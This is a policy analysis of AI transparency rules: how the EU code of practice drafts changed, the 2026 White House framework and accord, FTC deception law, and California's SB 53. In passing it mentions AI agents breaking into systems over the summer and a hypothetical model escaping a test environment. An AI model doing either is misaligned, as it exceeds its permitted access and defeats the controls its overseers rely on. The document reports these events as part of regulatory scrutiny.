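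OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code, but on 6 November the AI Office still asked them how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case they can't fully answer even a binding request.

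Virkkunen described the inquiries as a first step that could lead to formal investigations, though some news reports already call them an investigation. In November, the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, which may bring it information that developers leave out of their replies.

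## The EU code of practice: how the disclosure clauses changed between drafts

The EU code of practice went through three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text of July 2025. In that time its promises to the public became weaker, while several of those to the AI Office, outside testers and companies that build on other companies' models became stronger or more precise.

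The reasons for the early changes are fairly clear, because *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024), from December, includes notes explaining many of the changes to the November text. The final text has no such notes. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy of the final text, includes a statement from the drafters of the safety chapter, of whom Zacherl was one. They mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but don't connect these to particular clauses, so the reasons for the later changes mostly have to be inferred.

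| Clause | Earlier wording | Later wording | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing frameworks and model reports | December: "At a minimum", companies publish them or similar documents | July: "If and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks" | Weaker |
| Withholding commercial information | December: if the harm is "disproportionate to the societal benefit" | July: "to protect sensitive commercial information" | Weaker |
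| Publishing technical documentation | December: "encouraged to consider" | July: "encouraged to consider" | Unchanged |
| Publishing a summary of the copyright policy | December: "Publish a summary" | July: "encouraged to make publicly available" | Weaker |
| Extra information for companies that build on a model | December: no deadline | July: "no later than 14 days" | Stronger |
| Performance indicators | December: listed under many commitments | March: "does not include KPIs" | Mostly weaker |
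| Outside testing before release | December: "limited to a subset of the systemic risks" | July: the normal rule, with two exceptions | Mostly stronger |
| Outside access after release | December: "secure and non-restrictive access" | July: "adequate free access" | Mixed |
| Reporting serious incidents | December: "without undue delay" | July: fixed deadlines of two to 15 days | Stronger |

Two industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register show what companies wanted changed in the December draft. Microsoft's German subsidiary filed *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

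The other, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is a joint paper from unnamed model providers. Google's German subsidiary, which holds register number R001794 (Lobbyregister, *Google Germany GmbH*, 2025), sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February (Lobbyregister, 2025), but may not have written it alone. Microsoft was probably involved too, because its own paper contains one of the same sentences word for word.

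### Publishing safety frameworks and model reports

Companies objected that the November draft's clause on publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The December notes cite these objections as the reason for easing the clause, which now let companies publish a model card or system card instead of a summarised or redacted report. This was close to what SIIA, a trade association representing nearly 400 companies, had recommended in the opening consultation.

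In the December draft, public transparency was a separate commitment, Commitment 21. Companies would publish at least their safety frameworks and their model reports or similar documents. They could remove anything that would substantially increase systemic risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The Seoul pledge uses the same phrase, so many of the companies had already accepted this test.

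Draft performance indicators added deadlines. Companies would publish a model report within five days of releasing the model in the EU, and a new version of their framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office.

The joint paper argued that parts of Commitment 21 were still outside the Act's scope and raised confidentiality and security concerns. It acknowledged that redaction allowed some flexibility but asked the drafters to remove anything without a tangible safety benefit. Microsoft's shorter paper didn't mention the commitment.

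The final text moves public transparency from its own commitment to Measure 10.2, under a commitment called "Additional documentation". Companies publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures if published.

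The new condition is the most important change. Suppose a company finds that its model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and that its safeguards stop most but not all of these requests. The December draft would have required the company to publish something about this and justify anything it removed. Under the July text, it can first consider whether publication is necessary. It might argue that the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk without the public's help. Independent researchers could reply that they often find flaws companies and regulators miss. The measure doesn't specify who settles the question, so the company decides first and the AI Office may challenge its decision.

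The switch to summaries affects safety frameworks more than model reports. Companies would otherwise have published their frameworks in full, apart from any redactions, whereas the December draft already accepted model cards for model reports.

Removing the balancing test could also matter a great deal, because a company no longer has to weigh the commercial harm of a disclosure against its value to society. The December wording favoured publishing a test result that was both commercially sensitive and very useful to the public, while the July wording lets the company leave it out.

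The wording of the safety exception became narrower. In December, a company could remove anything that would substantially increase systemic risk, including instructions that might directly help an attacker. The July wording covers only information that would weaken safeguards or security. This probably makes little practical difference, because a company writing a high-level summary can omit dangerous details anyway.

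Companies also don't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A cheaper version of an older model might qualify, but a much more capable flagship wouldn't.

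This exemption is narrower than the frontier limit in the White House commitments, under which a company could arguably skip a report because a rival had released a more powerful model. Under the EU code, a company can use a rival's model as its reference only if it knows enough about that model to carry out a full risk assessment, and it usually won't know enough if the model is closed.

Measure 10.2 improves on Commitment 21 in one respect. If a company publishes a summary of a model report, the summary must describe the results of the company's risk assessment and the safeguards it used. In the December draft, this content appeared only as an example in a preliminary performance indicator.

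The AI Office gets much more information than the public does. It receives the whole model report by the time the model goes on sale, redacted only where national security law requires. The report includes all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version promptly. The company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

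### Who receives the technical documentation

The code's transparency chapter spells out the documentation that Article 53 requires. In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) introduced the Model Documentation Form, which collects this information in one place. The final version of the form marks each item with its intended recipient. The form developed from a table in the December draft, which divided the information as follows.

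| Information | Authorities, on request | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, release dates, licence and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| General description of the training data and how the company acquired it | Yes | Yes |
| Software and hardware needed to use the model | No | Yes |
| Training steps and the reasons for design choices | Yes | No |
| Names of web crawlers and of firms that label data | Yes | No |
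| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| All tests and their results | Yes | No |

A business building a medical chatbot on someone else's model would learn how many parameters the model has, but the table gave it no right to the test results. Nothing in the table automatically became public.

The joint paper proposed less detail even in the documentation for authorities. It suggested size bands instead of exact parameter counts, estimates instead of the number and type of chips, and "a general statement explaining any testing" instead of the tests and results. It also proposed removing descriptions of each training step, on the grounds that these were trade secrets. Microsoft made the same objection.

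Both papers said the documentation should follow the AI Act's text more closely, but the Act doesn't support everything they asked for. Article 53 requires documentation of the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", so a general statement about testing would not have met the law's requirements. The Act's annexes also list the number of parameters and energy consumption. The companies had a stronger case against details the drafters had added under these headings, such as who owned the training hardware and where it was.

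Microsoft seems to have been fairly satisfied with the third draft. In its April 2025 paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft welcomed the transparency section's closer alignment with the Act but objected that other provisions still went too far.

The December draft let national authorities request documentation directly from companies, but the March draft required them to go through the AI Office, and only when they strictly needed the information for their supervisory work. The March version looks more restrictive than Article 53, which names national authorities as recipients, although the code cites other articles of the Act in support.

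The final text also limits the AI Office's requests, which must state their legal basis and purpose. Under the chapter's introduction, requests may cover only items on the form that the office strictly needs at the time. But Measure 1.2 also covers "any additional information" necessary for the office's work. If a company cited the introduction to resist a broad request, the office would probably have the better argument, because the measure is what companies agreed to follow.

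Companies that build on a model gained the most from the final version. A provider must publish contact details for requests and supply the documentation intended for these companies. If they need more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, the provider must send it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. Trade secrets still limit what these companies can get. The provider must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale, which could help a business or regulator investigate a fault that appears much later.

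The public has no comparable right. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose some or all of the documentation, so a company could meet this standard by considering disclosure and deciding against it. The same sentence was in the December draft, so the wording isn't a late concession.

The copyright chapter's disclosure requirements became weaker. The December draft included a measure titled "Publish a summary of the internal copyright policy", but the final version only encourages companies to publish one. They still have to publish information about their web crawlers and how those crawlers respond when a website refuses permission to copy its content. Rightsholders can therefore learn how to block a crawler, but may not learn how the company handles copyright in the rest of its training data.

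### The performance indicators that disappeared

The December draft had three levels: broad commitments, more specific measures, and key performance indicators (KPIs) for judging whether a company had carried them out. Many of the KPIs included numbers, such as a 30-day deadline for giving outside researchers access to a released model after a formal request. The drafters described the KPIs as preliminary and asked for comments on them.

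In the March draft, the drafters dropped all the indicators and told participants not to expect them in the final version. They said they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and presented the draft as simpler.

Companies had complained about the indicators, but in removing them all, the drafters went further than either of the two German papers had requested. Microsoft wanted the indicators to be more streamlined and focused on outcomes. The joint paper asked the drafters to delete particular ones, including an indicator for a positive assessment by an external auditor.

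Removing the indicators made compliance harder to measure, especially for the public. Outsiders could easily have checked whether a company published a report within five days, but it is much harder for them to check whether it published everything that was "necessary".

Some numbers stayed in the measures or returned to them. The December draft required companies to assess every six months whether their safety frameworks were adequate. The joint paper proposed removing these assessments or making them annual, and the final text requires one every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. This is one of the closest matches between an industry request and the final wording. The compromise is reasonable, since a company has to respond to a serious problem without waiting for the annual assessment.

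### Outside testers kept most of their protections

Companies and their critics disagreed about outside testing. According to the December notes, companies worried that a strict requirement would amount to government approval before release, and said there were too few qualified testers. Others, including the Future of Life Institute, wanted outside testing to be mandatory. The institute argued that the code should require review by qualified, independent third parties, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025).

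The December compromise required outside assessment of a risk before release if a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The joint paper proposed making outside assessment optional, and encouraging it only when both conditions applied.

The final text requires independent outsiders to test the model, although companies had asked for an optional system. It makes exceptions if the model is similarly safe to a reference model or if the company can't find a qualified tester despite an early search. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The requirement covers only tests of the model, while the December draft also covered other parts of the risk assessment.

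They also failed to limit testers to the model's ordinary interface. The joint paper called deeper access a "red line" because it could expose the model to theft and reveal intellectual property. The final text still lets outside testers examine a model's internal calculations "as appropriate" and use a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can apply security measures to this access, and testers must agree to protect confidential information.

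The result was more mixed for researchers who study a model after its release. Microsoft objected that "non-restrictive" access went far beyond normal practice. The final text drops that phrase and the 30-day deadline for granting access, and it lets companies choose the researchers using criteria they publish. But it also describes the access in more detail. An "adequate number" of independent evaluators must be able to study the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt.

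The most important protection for the public in the final text is that companies may not retaliate against these researchers for publishing their findings, provided the researchers follow rules on matters such as user privacy and responsible disclosure. The joint paper had argued that outside assessors shouldn't be able to publish their results, because publication could discourage companies from cooperating with them.

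A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days (about six weeks), down from 60 days in a December indicator. It can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a flaw would materially increase the risk. This is a substantial gain, because none of the 12 company frameworks written after the Seoul pledge had promised not to suppress outside evaluators' findings.

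The protection is less clear for testers who examine a model before release. The December draft required companies to let these testers report their results independently. In the final version, the testers' reports go into the model report that companies send to the AI Office, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. A tester's contract may therefore determine whether the public sees the findings.

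### Faster incident reports, fewer rules on whistleblowing

Incident reporting also became stricter, although the reports go to authorities, not the public. The December draft required companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The final text gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies must keep the relevant records for at least five years, up from 12 months.

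The companies did get one qualification. The joint paper proposed that they should have to investigate only when there was a "reasonable suspicion" that their model was involved, and the deadlines now apply when a company establishes a connection or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". This seems sensible because people might often blame a widely used model for an accident, and it doesn't cancel the gain from fixed deadlines.

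The December draft included a separate whistleblower commitment, under which companies with more than 50 employees promised secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. The final text drops that commitment and mentions similar protections only as examples of a healthy risk culture. The change weakens protection less than it appears to, because the commitment mostly restated EU whistleblower law, which still applies. The safety chapter's drafters urged the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel, and it has since done so.

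### Why the public lost more than the AI Office

Company pressure explains some of the changes. According to the December notes, the publication rules were eased because of provider feedback. The drafters also clarified that a model report was due only at release, because companies feared that submitting it earlier would look like a request for approval. The notes are much better evidence of company influence than a similarity between a lobbying paper and a later draft. But the companies gave at least some of this feedback through a consultation that was also open to their critics, and the drafters may simply have found it persuasive.

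The pressure continued until the end of drafting. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) described increasing political pressure shortly before the March draft. In May, a joint industry statement from EuroISPA (2025) urged policymakers to prioritise innovation and simplification in the final code. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* objected that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. If so, those companies had a chance to influence Measure 10.2 that campaigners didn't.

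Company pressure alone doesn't explain which provisions were weakened, though. Testers largely kept their deeper access, even though the joint paper called it a red line, while public transparency, which took up one short paragraph near the end of the paper, became much weaker. Outside testing may have survived because it had organised supporters, or because the drafters believed the Act gave it a firmer legal basis.

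The drafters' wish for a shorter code explains even less about Measure 10.2, which has about 120 words, compared with about 110 in the main text of Commitment 21. Simplification is a better explanation for the missing performance indicators. Bitkom (2025), a German technology association, welcomed the final version as simpler and closer to the law.

Confidentiality was a more serious concern. CCIA Europe (2024), a technology industry association, warned in December that the draft code would endanger trade secrets and the security of AI models. This helps explain why the AI Office receives information that the public doesn't, since the Act requires authorities to keep it confidential. It could also explain the wider exception for commercial information. But the December draft already protected trade secrets unless the public benefit of disclosure outweighed the harm. The final text removed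 that condition, so it protects companies even when the public benefit is greater.

The drafters probably added the new condition on publication because the clause had lacked a legal basis. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't require them to publish their frameworks or model reports. In the December draft, the other governance commitments each began by citing the article of the Act they were meant to fulfil, but Commitment 21, which covered publication, cited none. The July version requires publication only where it is needed to "assess and/or mitigate" systemic risks, wording that closely follows the duty in Article 55.

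The legal argument is also only a partial explanation, since it accounts for the condition but not for all of the lost transparency. The joint paper also argued that the Act didn't require the December rules on researchers' access after release, yet the drafters kept much of that measure. They could have kept the balancing test for commercial information as well, because a company that has to publish a summary to reduce a risk could still weigh secrecy against the public benefit.

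Article 53 itself clearly requires developers to publish a summary of training content, even for open-source models, so the drafters couldn't make it optional. The code leaves the format to a template from the AI Office, which has already begun to demand missing summaries. A company that doesn't publish a safety summary under Measure 10.2 can argue that publication wasn't necessary, but it has no such legal argument for withholding the training summary.

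## The White House accord of 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration reached two voluntary arrangements with AI developers. The first, a framework President Trump ordered in June, lets developers show the government their most capable models before release. In the second, a one-page accord of 29 September, six companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits. Developers disclose information to officials under the framework and to their own boards under the accord, but neither requires them to make the findings public.

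### Early access for the government

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, officials had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to such models.

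A participating developer gives government officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government helps to choose these partners, which may get the model before the public does. Officials receive access on condition of confidentiality and nondisclosure. The arrangement is close to how a security agency treats an unpatched software flaw.

The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum.

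Earlier drafts were stricter. One draft set a 90-day review window, and an early unsigned version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the final order a "scaled-back version" of that draft, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two "nearly identical". Both descriptions could be fair if the shorter window was the main change.

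The order also dropped an idea that mattered more to the public, a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models. The administration had raised the possibility six months earlier, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order does not mention it.

### The unpublished framework

By early July the government was negotiating the details with companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad.

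Access abroad had already caused conflict. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models with foreign nationals, and the company temporarily disabled both, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. OpenAI and Anthropic considered the government's reviews inconsistent and hoped the framework would make them more predictable.

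A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House didn't publish the framework, even though it is unclassified.

Representatives of more than a dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, discussed the framework at the White House the next day. According to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), only the companies present would learn the details, and the framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework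 may have been less final than the White House said.

It is also unclear how much the companies shaped the text. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people who said that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the meeting. Perhaps the three had seen an early draft but not the final version.

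Classifying the benchmark is reasonable because published test tasks could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. The same reasoning doesn't obviously apply to the rest of the framework, such as which companies can take part and what they agree to. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules. Semafor makes the related point that companies outside the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to opt in.

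There is no public list of the companies that joined. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had participated. OpenAI's Sam Altman had volunteered that his company submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House to release the framework so that the public could see how the government was interpreting the law.

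The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. Yicai reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June to trusted partners, each approved by officials. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. If she is right, officials can learn a lot without a legal duty to disclose, but companies and the public have no published rules for judging officials' requests.

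### Four layers on one page

The accord of 29 September is public and fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign this one.

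The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. It describes four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
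2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord's wording is firmer in some places than in others. It says that companies "should" put these layers in place, which *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) treats as a suggestion. But it ends with the signatories declaring that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The most natural reading is that "should" addresses the whole industry, while the last sentence is a promise by the six signatories. A company that wanted to do less could still cite the word "should"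 to argue that the measures are optional.

The accord's disclosure clause is unusual because it names only recipients inside the company. The auditor reports to a board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to share the report further. PYMNTS and The National Law Review both note that companies don't have to publish their audit results. The company that paid for an independent assessment may therefore be the public's only source for the claim that its model passed.

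The National Law Review lists other gaps. The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, what methods to use or what a report should contain. The company chooses its own auditor, and no agency supervises compliance. The accord also doesn't say what the board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. Some of these omissions are understandable in a one-page agreement, but the missing details determine whether an audit is meaningful. An auditor that can inspect training records and talk to staff is far more useful than one that reads a company's summary of its own controls.

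The 2023 commitments included public reports on new models, but nobody checked the reports. The public may gain from the outside check that the accord adds, but it has lost the reports, which the accord doesn't mention. The risk of helping attackers would justify removing dangerous details from a published audit, but not withholding the auditor's name or the audit's overall conclusion.

### What the companies had asked for

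Eastland reports that the accord came out of a lunch and nearly two-hour meeting between Trump and almost two dozen technology executives. Neither her account nor Sanger's analysis, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026), identifies who drafted the text or when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies removed a publication clause or nobody proposed one.

The companies' aims are better documented. Earlier in September, Amodei had argued in an essay for slowing AI development until companies had their systems under control, and for placing outside experts inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators.

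Their wider demands differed. As of August, according to Yicai, OpenAI wanted Congress to pass a single national standard to replace state laws. Anthropic favoured mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, and opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. Google wanted an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary safety audits.

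The accord includes the outside evaluation, but not a law, a supervising body or a slower pace of development. This is roughly as expected, since six competitors and a president opposed to regulation all had to accept the text. The administration still made a concession in accepting outside evaluation. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development, and that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

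Sanger goes further and reports that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. The quoted text of the accord doesn't support this, since it provides only for an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who might visit only once a year. Sanger may have been thinking of Amodei's proposal or the companies' separate promises.

### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates, but the administration and the companies added some at a meeting on 3 December. The government's representatives came from its "Super Intelligence Force", a group Trump had created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. CNA (2026) reported the terms of the White House statement.

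| Layer | Milestone | Date | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
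| Board committee | Meet to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. An outsider can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor and expect a yes or no. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditor may also start work a month before the company has minimum standards for the controls under review, and would then have little to measure them against.

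The board review is the weakest milestone because a company that says it "will aim to" hold a meeting can miss the date without clearly breaking its commitment. Even a committee that meets on time may have only a few weeks of an auditor's work to consider.

The promise to announce a process is the only milestone that seems to involve public disclosure, and a company could meet it with a short press release. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the accord "nonbinding". All the deadlines were still in the future when Political Wire published the report on 4 December.

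### When a broken promise becomes deception

No law requires a company to join the accord, but one that misleads customers about keeping it could face legal action. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that making the commitments public could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against companies that break them. The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce.

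Under the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception, a case needs three elements:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead customers who interpreted it reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

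If a signatory hired no auditor by 31 December but kept telling business customers that it follows the accord, the case against it would be fairly strong. The claim would be specific and false, and a bank choosing an AI supplier could easily rely on it.

The case would be harder if the company had signed the accord but never mentioned it to customers. It could argue that a document Trump posted on social media was a political statement and didn't influence anyone's purchase. The FTC could answer by quoting the accord's language about building "trust with customers and the public", and Zuckerberg, who wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the companies' technology.

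Vague wording weakens a case because the agency must first show that the company's statement was misleading. The accord promises "robust" controls, and Cato asks who would decide whether a company's controls are robust. A developer whose model escaped a test environment could say that its controls were robust but imperfect, and courts often treat such general praise as opinion. The word "independent" causes a similar problem, since companies routinely describe auditors they hire and pay as independent.

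The FTC has acted against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary transatlantic privacy schemes. Many of these cases were easier to bring because the agency could check a register to see whether a company had let its certification lapse or never finished applying. The accord has no register or certificate. The FTC can demand internal documents, including unpublished audits, but it would first need a reason to look, such as a whistleblower's complaint or a visible accident.

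Even if the FTC wins, the case might not cost the company much at first. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't use its main route to federal court to recover customers' money. The usual result is an order to stop the deception, and the agency can seek penalties if the company later breaks that order.

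Facebook went through both stages. In 2011 it settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted an order that required regular outside privacy audits for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. An AI developer that broke the accord could similarly be legally required to undergo the audits it had promised voluntarily. The public still might not see those audits unless the order required publication.

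A company could probably avoid a deception case over its future conduct by openly withdrawing from the accord and no longer claiming to follow it. Deception law punishes companies for misleading people about their policies but doesn't require them to keep those policies.

It is unclear whether the FTC would want to bring a case. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). He is well placed to learn about a missed deadline, but he belongs to an administration that has presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump didn't mention the FTC when he listed agencies that could deal with problems. The omission is weak evidence, because Trump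 was talking about people who misuse models rather than companies that break the accord.

Cato worries about the opposite risk, that the government will have too much freedom to punish. The accord doesn't define the government's powers or specify whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Officials who disliked a developer could treat a small lapse as a serious breach, or use other tools such as export controls. Clearer wording would reduce this risk as well, because a company could show it had done what it promised.

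### Supporters and critics

Supporters value the accord for its speed and flexibility. Sacks, despite his earlier view of outside assessments, called it "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". Cato likes that companies can choose auditors without a government licensing system, and argues that audit records could help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which new models could quickly make obsolete.

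These are good arguments for using audits, but most would apply equally to mandatory audits. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that voluntary pledges weren't enough even then, and that the case for government action is clearer now that models are more capable. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other firms, so he isn't a detached observer, though several of those firms have asked for regulation.

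Sanger himself objects that the companies' existing safeguards had just failed, since developers discovered nearly all of the summer's break-ins by AI agents only after they happened. This counts against relying on internal controls, the accord's first layer, but less against outside audits, which might have found the faults earlier.

Coverage is another problem. Cato points out that a new developer could ignore the accord, and that smaller companies had no say in a text that courts might treat as an industry standard. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings could produce the missing rules for auditors. But Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

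The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants Congress to require testing, evaluation and incident reports for the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026). The accord covers testing and evaluation, at least loosely, but has no provision for reporting incidents to anyone outside the company, even though the summer's break-ins were a major reason the executives came to the White House.

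## Binding disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have turned parts of the voluntary codes into law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Legislators negotiated these laws much as officials had negotiated the codes, but legislatures publish successive versions of a bill. The changes to SB 53 are therefore much easier to trace than changes to the White House commitments, for which no draft is public.

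### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 followed the failure of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. SB 1047 would have regulated how companies build frontier models as well as what they disclose. Developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut a model down before they started training it. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. An outside auditor would have written a report, which the state's Attorney General could have read without redactions.

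Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that the state needed enforceable safeguards but wanted them "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

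SB 53 started in 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, after the working group had finished its report. The Assembly's privacy committee strengthened those duties that month, and amendments on 5 September removed some of the committee's additions.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 after committee, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
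|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models that used over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
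| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power, then 30% for later violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

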